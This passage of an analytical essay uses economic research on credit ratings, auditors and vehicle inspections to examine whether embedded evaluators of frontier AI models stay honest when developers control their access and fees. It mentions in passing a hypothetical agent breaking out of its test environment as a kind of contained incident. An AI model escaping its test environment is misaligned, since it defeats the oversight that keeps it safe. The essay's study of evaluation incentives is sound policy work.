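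On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, AFP reports, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and it should not have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept any reward that depends on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the second condition. METR seems to meet all three, but only if free computing and continued access don't count as rewards that depend on findings. Access in effect becomes such a reward if a developer withdraws it after a critical report.

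Evaluators can also work for the prospect of better access, which is the closest thing in AI to lowballing. SecureBio is in Anthropic's lowest access tier, but Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and publication rights once it had finished its current review. SecureBio therefore accepts poor terms in the hope of better ones, and the company it is reviewing decides whether it gets them. Anthropic wants to build a working relationship with new evaluators first, which is sensible but amounts to a probationary period.

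Another proposal would make evaluators more dependent on each client by reducing the number they can have. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each would have only one developer to please, and DeAngelo's bond would disappear. If it applied only to individuals, an organisation could still withstand losing a developer, but each team would depend on one company for its current work. METR has since agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the stricter version has not been adopted.

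Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners or offer them better access if they are friendly. Anthropic could come closer to that arrangement by guaranteeing METR's access for a fixed period, whatever METR reports. In DeAngelo's example, if the client can't leave until the end of the fifth year but can then choose whether to renew, the quasi-rent at risk at the start of the second year falls from $0.5m to $0.34m. Ruling out renewal would reduce it to zero, but the developer would then have to train a new evaluator every few years, and there are few to choose from.

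## Does competition among inspectors make them lenient?

More competition among evaluators may not reduce the power that developers can have over them when there are few clients. Competition rewards firms for pleasing whoever chooses them, and a developer may prefer the evaluator most likely to pass its model. Most of the evidence on this comes from credit ratings and car inspections.

### Publishing the best of several verdicts

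Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and asked rating agencies how likely these were to default. An agency first gave the bank a private rating and usually earned its fee only if the bank published that rating. A bank that disliked the rating could try another agency, a practice known as ratings shopping.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. In their model, each rating is right on average but contains some random error. The seller sees one or two ratings and decides which to publish.

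The effect depends on how much the ratings differ. Take a product whose true quality is 60 out of 100. If it is simple, ratings typically miss by 2 points (the standard deviation), and if it is complex, by 20. A seller that always publishes only the best rating will on average publish these:

| Ratings obtained | Simple product | Complex product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 61 | 71 |
| 3 | 62 | 77 |
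| 5 | 62 | 83 |

In the model, sellers sometimes publish both ratings, because buyers pay more when they are surer of what they are getting. Sellers hide the lower rating when it is far enough below the other, which happens more often with complex products. Skreta and Veldkamp also point out that a seller who plans to shop for ratings has a reason to make its product more complex.

This works only if buyers don't realise that sellers are withholding ratings. Otherwise they would assume any unpublished rating was bad, like the regulator in the persuasion example, and sellers would have to publish everything. Skreta and Veldkamp think investors missed the change because their experience came from simpler securities. Sales of one complex kind, collateralised debt obligations, grew from under $10bn in 2000 to nearly $200bn in 2006. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that the bad ratings might have been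 bad luck, and that ruling this out would take many years of data.

Dangerous-capability tests are closer to the complex case, since two competent teams can get very different results from the same model if they give it different tools or amounts of time. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators mostly examine different questions, so OpenAI has little chance to shop among them, but outsiders also rarely have a second verdict on the same question.

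### When the raters can lie too

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also models agencies that can lie. Some investors take ratings at face value, and others understand the agencies' incentives. An agency that rates a product as good against its own evidence loses its future business if the product then defaults.

For example, if an agency's evidence is right 80% of the time and a bad product defaults 20% of the time, a lie has a 16% chance of being exposed. An agency that would lose $10m of future profits if exposed would therefore lie for any fee above $1.6m. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and fees are therefore higher.

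A competitor reduces the fee an agency can earn for a false rating, because a second good rating adds less than the first, but it also reduces the future profits the agency would lose if caught. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out. With the numbers above, an agency stays honest only if it values the future more than 6.25 times as much as the present, whether or not it has a rival.

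Competition still does harm, because it lets sellers shop for good ratings. A bad product has a 20% chance of a good rating from one honest agency, and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. A trusting investor who sees a single good rating thinks the product is 80% likely to be good. An investor who realises that the other agency must have rated it bad puts the chance at 50%. Sellers then often set prices that only trusting investors will pay. Bolton and colleagues found that one honest agency is better for society than two honest ones that sellers can shop between, although two honest agencies are better than one dishonest one. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, were more pessimistic, finding that agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly.

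In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the best arrangement is to make the seller buy ratings from both agencies, pay for them whether they are good or bad, and let investors see both. The agencies then have no reason to lie, and the seller can't shop for the better rating. But an agency paid in advance has little reason to work hard, so someone has to check its methods. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three main agencies to charge upfront, but sellers could still decline to publish a bad rating.

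OpenAI's older testing contracts already had fees that didn't depend on results. A rule against shopping for a lenient evaluator would also have to make developers disclose every evaluation they commission, including any they cancel. Even then, a developer could informally ask several evaluators what they expected to find before hiring one.

### Cars that pass when they shouldn't

Many governments require emissions tests for cars and let private garages do them. The driver chooses and pays the garage and wants a pass, but other people breathe the exhaust. Similarly, outsiders would bear most of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

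Researchers don't know how much a car really pollutes, so they infer leniency from patterns in the results. In 1998 Thomas Hubbard compared private and state-run stations in California and reported that private inspectors were more likely to help cars pass, after allowing for differences between the cars. The cars may also differ in ways the records don't show, which weakens this approach.

Hubbard reported in 2002 that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to an inspection station that had passed them before than to one that had failed them. Drivers also tended to choose stations with high pass rates. This gives stations a reason to pass cars that should fail, though it doesn't prove that any did.

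Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder (2008) followed inspectors who worked for more than one station. After accounting for differences between the cars, they found that inspectors quickly moved towards the pass rate that was normal at each station, which suggests that pass rates do not depend only on an inspector's skill or honesty. Personal integrity may therefore protect an AI evaluator's verdicts less than one would hope if the evaluator's employer wants to please developers.

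The most direct evidence on competition is a 2013 study by Victor Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Michael Toffel of 28 million vehicle inspections at more than 11,000 stations in New York. Stations with more rivals nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested, and were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New stations seemed to use leniency to win customers. Price limits probably made this worse, because a station that can't offer a cheaper test has to compete in other ways.

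Bennett and colleagues allowed for the characteristics of the vehicles, so cleaner cars are less likely to explain the higher pass rates at stations with more competition. Owners of dirty cars also have the most reason to look for a lenient station, which would make such stations look stricter than they are. A more innocent explanation is that competition encourages garages to tune cars before testing them. That might explain part of the higher pass rates, but it is a less natural explanation for the leniency of new stations.

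Paulina Oliva (2015) detected outright fraud in Mexico City's car emissions tests. A technician who took a bribe could test a clean car and record the result under the dirty car's registration. The results of cars tested one after another are normally unrelated, after accounting for the cars' age and type. But if a technician keeps using the same clean car, several results in a row will be similar. Oliva looked for these runs and estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars had paid bribes, typically about $20.

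Sweden ended its vehicle inspection monopoly in 2010 and let private companies compete. Osmis Habte and Håkan Holm studied this market and found that competition made inspectors more lenient there too. Their evidence is useful because the tests cover a car's general roadworthiness as well as its emissions, and drivers have some personal interest in knowing that their brakes work.

None of these methods would work well for frontier AI, because they need many similar cases. If one evaluator passed nine of ten models and another passed seven of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, even if the two were equally strict. Regulators would have to find leniency by reviewing individual evaluations.

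### The third rating agency

Unlike emissions tests, credit ratings can be compared with what happens later, because some companies default. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and S&P. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others. In the industries where it grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

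In 2015 Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this result, arguing that industries where Fitch had a larger market share may have differed in other ways that also affected ratings. When they controlled for this, they found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

In another case, the new agency was stricter. A.M. Best was the only agency that rated American insurers until S&P entered the market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips showed in 2012 that S&P required more from an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. The insurers that chose to get a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. They wanted to stand out from weaker insurers with the same grade, and a lenient rating wouldn't have helped them.

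Competition can encourage strictness if clients gain from passing a hard test. Drivers gain nothing from passing a harder emissions test, and frontier AI developers fall somewhere between drivers and clients who do gain. A bank buying an AI system might pay more for one with a demanding certificate, but it has less reason to care about harms to people who aren't its customers.

### Regulators for hire

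Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. In these "regulatory markets", governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Governments would license the regulators, set the results they had to achieve, and refuse to renew the licences of those that failed. Recent IVO laws and bills follow a similar idea, though some leave verification voluntary. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

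The main argument for regulatory markets is that legislators understand AI less well than the companies they regulate, and that detailed legislation will soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their tests quickly, and competition would push them to find better and cheaper methods. The government would only have to specify the outcome it wanted, such as a low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

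In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would shop for a lenient verifier, as banks shopped for ratings, and that the threat to revoke licences wouldn't prevent this. To know whether a verifier is lax, the state has to check its technical judgements. If the state has experts who can do that, it has much less need for private verifiers.

Weil reports that the proponents' favourite reply is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American certifier whose mark buyers trust even though manufacturers pay it to test their electrical goods and other products. Weil answers that the buyers of these products are usually the people they might injure, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers can trust. UL also began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. Weil would prefer insurers to do the verifying in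 AI as well.

The proposal's better reply is that measuring results is easier than writing rules. A government doesn't need to understand a self-driving car's software to count its crashes, and could drop a verifier whose clients' cars crashed too often. But it can't measure results for disasters that have never happened, so it has to judge a verifier's work on those by reviewing the verifier's reasoning.

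Reviewing a sample of certificates takes less work than testing every model. If a lax certificate earns a verifier an extra $5m, and being caught would lose it a licence worth $50m, the state has to catch more than one lax certificate in ten to deter it. Reviewers who can recognise half of the lax certificates they check would need to check just over one certificate in five, and reviewers who can recognise only a quarter would need to check just over two in five. So the state needs fewer experts than the verifiers have, but its experts can't be much less skilled.

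*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how such reviews might work. A public or independent body would check randomly chosen evaluations, the most consequential ones and those that attracted credible complaints. A verifier whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would be barred from new work and could lose its status. This approach comes from the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies.

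Because AI evaluation lacks the agreed standards that accounting has, Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what a reviewer can already check, such as a verifier's expertise and its written quality-control procedures, but a lax verifier could have both. They also warn that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share professional and social circles with developers' staff. The state would presumably have to recruit its reviewers from the same small group.

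The state also needs enough verifiers that it could manage without one. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, four large accounting firms were left. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of reducing the number to three. A market with two or three AI verifiers would have the same problem. More verifiers would make the threat of revocation more believable, but would also give developers more chances to shop for a lenient one.

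### Why bounties for catching cheats can backfire

Governments could also pay verifiers to be strict. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a government that wants careful auditors but can't tell them from careless ones. In the model, careful auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies but lose 1 unit on their work for clients, while careless auditors catch none and break even.

Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not keep them careful, because companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. Companies with a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. As in the inspection game, the auditor then stops being careful, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

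Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. This table shows what auditors would earn with a generous bounty of 5 and with the refundable payment of 1.2 that the researchers used:

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Refundable payment: careful auditor | Refundable payment: careless auditor |
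|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty rewards careful auditors only when companies cheat whatever the auditor does. The refundable payment rewards them for deterring companies that would otherwise cheat. Even with this payment, careless auditors earn more than careful ones once all companies are safe (see the last row). Some auditors then become careless, and unsafe behaviour can return.

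Bova and colleagues simulated how these incentives affect, over time, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that copy their more successful peers. With bounties, almost no auditors stayed careful. With refundable payments, many stayed careful in the cases that matter most, where a company gains from taking a risk that is bad for society. The benefit was smaller with only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number of frontier developers.

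The researchers also tried a government regulator that detected unsafe companies as well as a careful auditor did. It deterred more of them than private auditors did, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for speed to be better for society. Private auditors caused fewer of these delays because they stopped being careful when care wasn't profitable.

Weil's objection applies again to the refundable payment, because the government has to discover what the auditors missed. In the model it always does. If it didn't, a payment of 1.2 would make it worthwhile for auditors to be careful only if the government discovered more than 83% of the misses. A payment of 5 would lower that threshold to 20%, but Bova and colleagues found that large payments lead auditors to police companies even when it would be better for society if the companies moved faster.

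Their model also leaves out shopping for an auditor, because it assigns companies to auditors, whereas New York's drivers could choose which garage inspected their cars. A developer that could choose its auditor would avoid the careful ones, leaving them with no audits to be paid for.

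## Can reputation keep evaluators honest when failures are rare?

Clients and the public can also punish a careless auditor by going elsewhere, but like the government, they first have to discover what it missed. Auditors and rating agencies have long argued that the threat of losing business is enough to keep them honest, because no single client is worth their reputation. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, quotes Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who accepted this argument in a case about the bank Continental Illinois. He reasoned that the bank's auditor would lose far more from a reputation for hiding fraud than it could earn from two years of fees.

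### How likely must exposure be?

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm that could secretly cut quality will keep its promises if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than what it would save. The firm has to charge more than its costs, because one that only breaks even loses nothing when its customers leave.

An auditor therefore stays honest when the future profit it would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure, exceeds its gain from a lenient report. Suppose an evaluator would lose future profit worth $50m today if exposed, and would gain $1m by clearing a doubtful model. The chance of exposure must then exceed 2% to keep it honest.

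Reputation keeps an evaluator honest only if the income it expects to lose by lying exceeds what it gains. Company auditors can meet this requirement fairly easily. McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, assume that when a company fails, an investigation always reveals whether its auditor lied. If a company in bad shape has a 40% chance of failing, an auditor with $50m of future income at stake would refuse any bribe below $20m. But suppose a wrongly cleared AI model has only a 0.1% chance of causing a harm that investigators trace back to the evaluator. An evaluator with the same $50m at stake would then expect to lose only $50,000 by lying. To deter it from lying for a gain of $1m, its future income would have to be worth at least $1bn.

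The value of the evaluator's future income also depends on how long it expects to stay in business. At 10% interest, $5m a year is worth $50m today if it continues forever. If the evaluator thinks it has an even chance each year of closing for some unrelated reason, such as losing a grant, its future income is worth only about $4.2m. The chance of exposure then has to be 24% to keep it honest.

Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, studied the extreme case, in which nobody can ever check a rating. Investors who abandoned an agency whenever a product it had praised defaulted would eventually abandon an honest agency too, because good products sometimes default. Elamin proved that ratings can't stay reliable then, however much the agency cares about its future. If there is any chance of a check, an agency that cares enough about its future can be honest.

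Elamin uses this to explain why agencies rated company bonds reasonably well before 2008 but failed with mortgage securities. Analysts could compare a bond's rating with the company's published accounts, but the documents for mortgage securities often included little information about the loans inside them. One agency analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", while worrying that the rating missed half of the deal's risk.

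Some verdicts on AI models are like bond ratings. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a chatbot refuses to help with hacking, users will find out within days of its release. Verdicts on models that a developer uses only internally are more like ratings of mortgage securities, because few outsiders can check them.

### Spending a good name

A good reputation can give a rating agency a reason to lie. In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), investors can't tell an agency that is always honest from one that is honest only when honesty is profitable. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in their survey, *Credit Rating Industry*, that the fee for a high rating rises as investors become more confident that the agency is the honest kind. An opportunistic agency can therefore build a reputation by rating truthfully, then profit from it by selling high ratings.

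A hypothetical example shows why the temptation grows. An evaluator is paid only if it clears the model. As trust in the evaluator grows, its fee doubles each year from $1m to $8m and then stays there. The evaluator finds one dangerous model, and all later models are safe. The interest rate is 10%.

| Year of the dangerous model | Fee lost by reporting it | Value of later fees | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
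|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | $71m | 1.4% |
| 2 | $2m | $76m | 2.6% |
| 3 | $4m | $80m | 5% |
| 4 or later | $8m | $80m | 10% |

If the chance of exposure is 4%, the evaluator reports the danger in the first two years and hides it after that. Its early record of tough verdicts would therefore mislead anyone who later relied on that record.

Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only when enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. In the example, if the evaluator would also lose other work worth $120m on exposure, the requirement in year four falls to 4%. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency in their model is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. They report that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating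 rose over the eight years they studied. Honest error could explain some of this rise. Jeon and Lovo note that the model Fitch used in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising.

Elamin objects that a scandal in one line of business may not spread to the others. Moody's income from rating complex products fell sharply after the crisis, but its other rating income dipped only slightly and soon grew again. The same may be true of Accenture's other business.

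Other economists have more faith in reputation. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that it keeps ratings sound, and that the distortions come from sellers who don't have to reveal their ratings and from regulators who rely on them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, find that reputation's effect depends on the economy. Ratings are more likely to be inaccurate in a boom, partly because there is more fee income to earn and more competition to hire analysts. AI evaluators are working in a boom, and developers are recruiting people with the same skills.

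### One name for the public, another for clients

An auditor may want clients to think it is lenient while the public thinks it is strict. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) shows that rating agencies can build such a "double reputation" in markets with few issuers (the companies whose products they rate).

A rating agency can gain a reputation for leniency among issuers because issuers know more than investors about the products being rated. If the agency gives a bad product a good rating and the product happens not to default, investors learn nothing, but the issuer knows the agency was lenient and can bring it more work. When there are few issuers, each returns often enough for its good opinion to matter to the agency.

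In the earlier example, an evaluator gained $1m from a lenient report. If the report also persuaded developers to give the evaluator further work worth $5m, the chance of exposure needed to deter it would be 12% instead of 2%. Frontier AI has fewer clients than the mortgage securities market, and developers usually know their own systems better than the public does. But a lie may be harder to keep secret in AI, because a developer's staff may recognise a false clearance, and any of them could tell a journalist.

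A study of bank ratings cited by Jeon and Lovo found that agencies gave better ratings to large banks and to banks likely to bring them more business, which is consistent with Frenkel's model. In a laboratory experiment, Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, had issuers pay in advance, published every rating they requested and penalised agencies for false ones. In theory, agencies should always tell the truth under these rules and issuers should never request a rating, but issuers often did, and agencies often repaid them with undeserved good ratings. Upfront fees and compulsory publication, which stop issuers from shopping for ratings, may therefore not be enough to stop agencies from favouring the issuers who hire them.

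### Do clients leave an auditor that fails?

The best evidence comes from countries where investors rarely sue auditors, because clients who leave an auditor there are probably reacting to its reputation. Kanebo, a Japanese cosmetics company, revealed a huge accounting fraud in 2004. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended Kanebo's auditor, ChuoAoyama, for two months. ChuoAoyama was PwC's local affiliate and one of Japan's largest audit firms. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of its clients left after the suspension. Larger clients and those with more opportunities to grow were more likely to leave, which fits the idea that they most needed a credible auditor. But some clients may have left only because they needed an auditor who could work during those two months.

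Three-quarters of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed despite an official sanction. If exposure cost the evaluator in the first example only a quarter of its $50m, the chance of exposure would have to be 8% instead of 2%. But ChuoAoyama's successor firm, Misuzu, also collapsed. *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* (Murase, Numata and Takeda) reports that the former clients who cared most about reputation tended to avoid Misuzu. The damage also reached companies unconnected to Kanebo. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* finds that share prices fell among American clients of PwC and of the other big firms with Japanese affiliates.

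Rothenberg cites a similar case in Germany, where KPMG lost significantly more clients than usual after a fraud at ComROAD, a company it audited. Nobody had sued KPMG or opened a regulatory investigation over the failure by the end of 2005, so clients don't always wait for an official sanction before leaving.

British evidence on whether criticism hurts auditors is mixed. McLennan and Park describe a 1990 study in which auditors criticised by the government lost clients and charged new ones less, and a 1999 study that found no fall in demand after criticism. They suggest that ordinary criticism does little harm, while an occasional decisive event, such as Arthur Andersen's shredding of documents, destroys a firm's reputation. If the same is true of AI evaluation, a string of doubtful reports might do an evaluator little harm.

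### Reputation needs a barrier to entry

Klein and Leffler's condition requires the honest firm to earn a profit, and new competitors can eliminate that profit. If competition cut the evaluator's profit from $5m a year to $1m, its future income would be worth $10m and the chance of exposure would have to be 10% to keep it honest. In McLennan and Park's model, auditors with good reputations charge more and refuse bribes, while the rest charge less and accept them. As the number of auditors with good reputations grows, the premium they can charge eventually falls, and past a certain point they start accepting bribes too. A state that licensed many AI verifiers so that it could close a bad one without running short would weaken each verifier's own incentive to be honest.

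However, barriers to entry also protect bad incumbents. From 1975, American financial regulation relied on ratings from government-recognised agencies. To be recognised, an agency had to be nationally known already, which was hard to achieve without recognition. Jeon and Lovo report that regulators recognised four more agencies over the next 25 years, and that mergers then reduced the total to the original three.

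Official recognition can also make reputation matter less. In 1999 Frank Partnoy argued that issuers buy ratings largely because the rules require them, whether or not anyone believes the ratings. This would explain why the big agencies stayed powerful after 2008. If a law required every frontier model to have a certificate from an IVO, developers would need the certificate even if the public had stopped trusting it.

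### Warnings that nobody can confirm

When disasters are rare, an evaluator that wants to be proved right will usually say that a model is safe. Jeon and Lovo describe a 2012 model by Beatriz Mariano in which a rating agency that wants to seem accurate ignores its own evidence if default is unlikely enough. Suppose one AI model in 100 is dangerous and a test for danger is right 80% of the time. A model that fails the test still has only about a 4% chance of being dangerous. An evaluator that cared only about its record would clear the model, although a 4% chance of catastrophe might be a good reason to stop a release.

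A warning can also prevent the events that would have confirmed it. In Jeon and Lovo's model, a new agency has a limited time to prove that it is more accurate than an established one. If it reports that a project is bad, investors don't fund it, and nobody learns whether the agency was right. Similarly, if a developer shelves a model after a bad report, the evaluator can't show that it prevented anything.

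Smaller events might provide evidence sooner. Suppose one in ten wrongly cleared models causes a contained incident, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment before staff stop it. If that cost the evaluator a fifth of its $50m, the expected loss would be $1m, equal to the gain from leniency. Near misses could have the same effect. But developers usually see these events first, and outsiders may treat them as the ordinary criticism that auditors survive.

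Disagreement between evaluators is another possible signal. If a second team retested one cleared model in ten and caught half of the mistakes in those models, each mistake would have a 5% chance of being exposed. The teams would have to share their transcripts, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the first team had been lenient or had just used different tools.

The incidents of 2026 have hardly tested whether reputation keeps evaluators honest. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have contradicted any outside evaluator's verdict, since evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. METR investigated the attack and later gained wider access at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft of its credentials in August, a lapse in its own security, didn't stop either company from granting that access. Perhaps the companies valued its candour in disclosing the theft,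 or had few alternatives.

### Evaluators with a mission

The reputation condition includes only financial incentives, but METR takes no fees, and many people work on AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. An evaluator whose staff would give up $1m rather than sign a false report will be honest even with no chance of exposure. This is the best reason to prefer nonprofits for verdicts that nobody can check.

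Mathis and colleagues do allow for such people, since some agencies in their model are always honest, but outsiders can't identify them. As the public comes to trust nonprofits more, an organisation that only imitates them gains more from calling itself a nonprofit.

Sincere commitment to its mission can also make an evaluator lenient. If it believes its presence inside a developer makes a disaster less likely, it has a reason to soften a report that might end its access. METR and Redwood admitted to a similar worry about their Hugging Face report.

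Evaluators can make their honesty more credible by taking positions that risk losing a client. Apollo did this when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, since an evaluator that wanted only repeat business could have reported that its tests had found little wrong. But an opportunistic evaluator that was still building its reputation might also have declined, so such decisions will be better evidence of honesty once an evaluator is well established and has more to gain from a false clearance.

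## Can the tester and the tested strike a bargain behind the regulator's back?

An evaluator may soften its report on its own to keep its access, or it may agree with the developer to hide what it found in return for a share of the developer's gain. Economists call such a secret agreement a side contract. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole worked out how to prevent side contracts and what that would cost.

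### The price of silence

Tirole's model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who in AI would be a regulator, an evaluator and a developer. It works like this:

1. The regulator promises the evaluator a payment that depends on its report.
2. The developer knows something it wants to hide, such as that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.
3. The evaluator investigates. Sometimes it finds proof and sometimes it finds nothing. The proof is hard information, so the evaluator can hide it but can't invent it.
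4. If the evaluator has proof, the developer can offer it something for reporting that it found nothing.
5. The evaluator reports, and the regulator allows or blocks the release.

The regulator can't just punish evaluators that find nothing, because honest ones often find nothing too. But it can make disclosure pay at least as well as silence. A developer will pay no more for silence than it would lose if the proof came out, and the evaluator gets less than that. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, assumed that a favour worth $1 to a regulatory agency costs the firm more than $1. Cash exposes both sides to prosecution, and officials value entertainment less than the money spent on it.

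Suppose keeping a release on schedule is worth $100m to a developer, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth five cents to the evaluator. The developer's best offer is then worth $5m to the evaluator, so the regulator must pay at least $5m for a damaging finding. In this report's first example, one system in five is dangerous and the test catches three in four of those. With those proportions, the regulator would pay for a damaging finding on 15% of assessments, an average of $0.75m per assessment.

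The regulator could recover the $0.75m by cutting the evaluator's basic fee. But there is a 20% chance that ten assessments in a row would find nothing, which would leave the evaluator $7.5m short. A small nonprofit couldn't take that risk, and in Tirole's model collusion is expensive to prevent because the supervisor dislikes risk.

The required reward depends heavily on the stake and on how much value the favours lose:

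| Value to the evaluator of $1 spent on favours | Reward needed if the stake is $20m | Reward needed if the stake is $100m | Reward needed if the stake is $300m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1m | $5m | $15m |
| 25 cents | $5m | $25m | $75m |
| $1 | $20m | $100m | $300m |

In the last column, the developer faces a $200m fine as well as the $100m delay. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, and so the cost of preventing collusion. Becker's argument for enormous fines leaves out this effect. In Kofman and Lawarree's model, maximum deterrence isn't worth having even if punishments can be unlimited and audits are free.

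Laffont and Tirole studied a regulated monopoly whose regulator reports to Congress. Their main remedy for collusion is to reduce what the firm gains by hiding its costs. Suppose the firm knows whether a job will cost it $80m or $100m, but Congress doesn't. If Congress pays a fixed $100m, a low-cost firm keeps $20m, and it will spend up to that much to stop the regulator from revealing its costs. If Congress lets the firm keep only half of any saving, that amount falls to $10m, but the firm has less reason to save.

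An AI regulator could similarly respond to some findings with a limited release that costs the developer $20m instead of a full delay that costs $100m. The required reward would fall from $5m to $1m. For the most serious findings, though, a limited release might not be safe enough.

People other than developers may also want evidence hidden. In Laffont and Tirole's model, consumer groups such as environmentalists can also induce the agency to withhold evidence. A donor who wants AI development to slow down might prefer an evaluator not to publish evidence that a model is safe. Pressure from developers and pressure from such donors don't necessarily cancel out, because each side pays to hide different facts.

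### What a bounty does to false alarms

In Tirole's model, a bounty can't cause false alarms because the evaluator can't invent proof, but a real evaluator can keep testing a safe model until it does something alarming. Suppose each round of tests costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of producing something that looks damaging. With a $5m bounty, each round brings in $250,000 on average, which is more than it costs, so the evaluator will keep testing. Over 20 rounds, it has a 64% chance of at least one such result. A developer that submits 27 versions of a model to a leaderboard is using the same trick.

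One solution is to pay only for findings that another team reproduces. If the other team confirms nine in ten real findings and one in ten false ones, the bounty has to rise to about $5.6m for a real finding to still earn $5m on average. A round of tests on a safe model then earns about $28,000 on average, less than the round costs.

An evaluator might also threaten to publish a damaging report that it knows is wrong. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, rule this out by assuming that an auditor can falsify evidence only with the agent's help. They remark that economists seemed not to have studied such framing. They also cap the auditor's reward at what the agent stands to lose, because with a larger reward the two sides could arrange a damaging finding and split the difference. For example, if a delay cost a small developer only $2m, the developer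 could in principle help an evaluator claim a $5m bounty.

A bounty also pays evaluators who would have been honest without it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), a principal can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to reward both for refusing bribes and may do better to tolerate some collusion. If nine evaluators in ten are honest anyway, the regulator pays ten $5m bounties for each finding that a dishonest evaluator would have hidden. If the bounties are counted as a full cost, they are worthwhile only when a hidden finding does more than $50m of harm. Findings about catastrophic risks easily meet that threshold, but many others wouldn't.

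### Paying evaluators not to look

The developer can also make its offer before the evaluator has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this bargain to Tirole's model. The agent pays the supervisor not to monitor, so the supervisor never finds any evidence to hide.

A $5m bounty may be too small to stop the evaluator from agreeing not to investigate. Suppose neither side knows what an investigation will find, and there is a 15% chance that it will find something damaging. Avoiding it is worth $15m on average to the developer, so the developer could offer favours worth up to $0.75m. The evaluator's expected bounty is also $0.75m, but it saves the cost of the work if it doesn't investigate. If the work costs $0.5m, the bounty has to be about $8.3m to make investigating the better choice. If the work costs almost nothing, $5m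 is still about enough. Bac and Kucuksenel similarly find that a principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

In 1995, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png modelled an inspector who has to work to measure a factory's pollution and may take a bribe to under-report it. The hope of a bribe makes the inspector work harder, because the factory has no reason to bribe an inspector who has found nothing. Mookherjee and Png nevertheless concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, and that the regulator should design their pay to eliminate bribery.

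### Sending someone else to check

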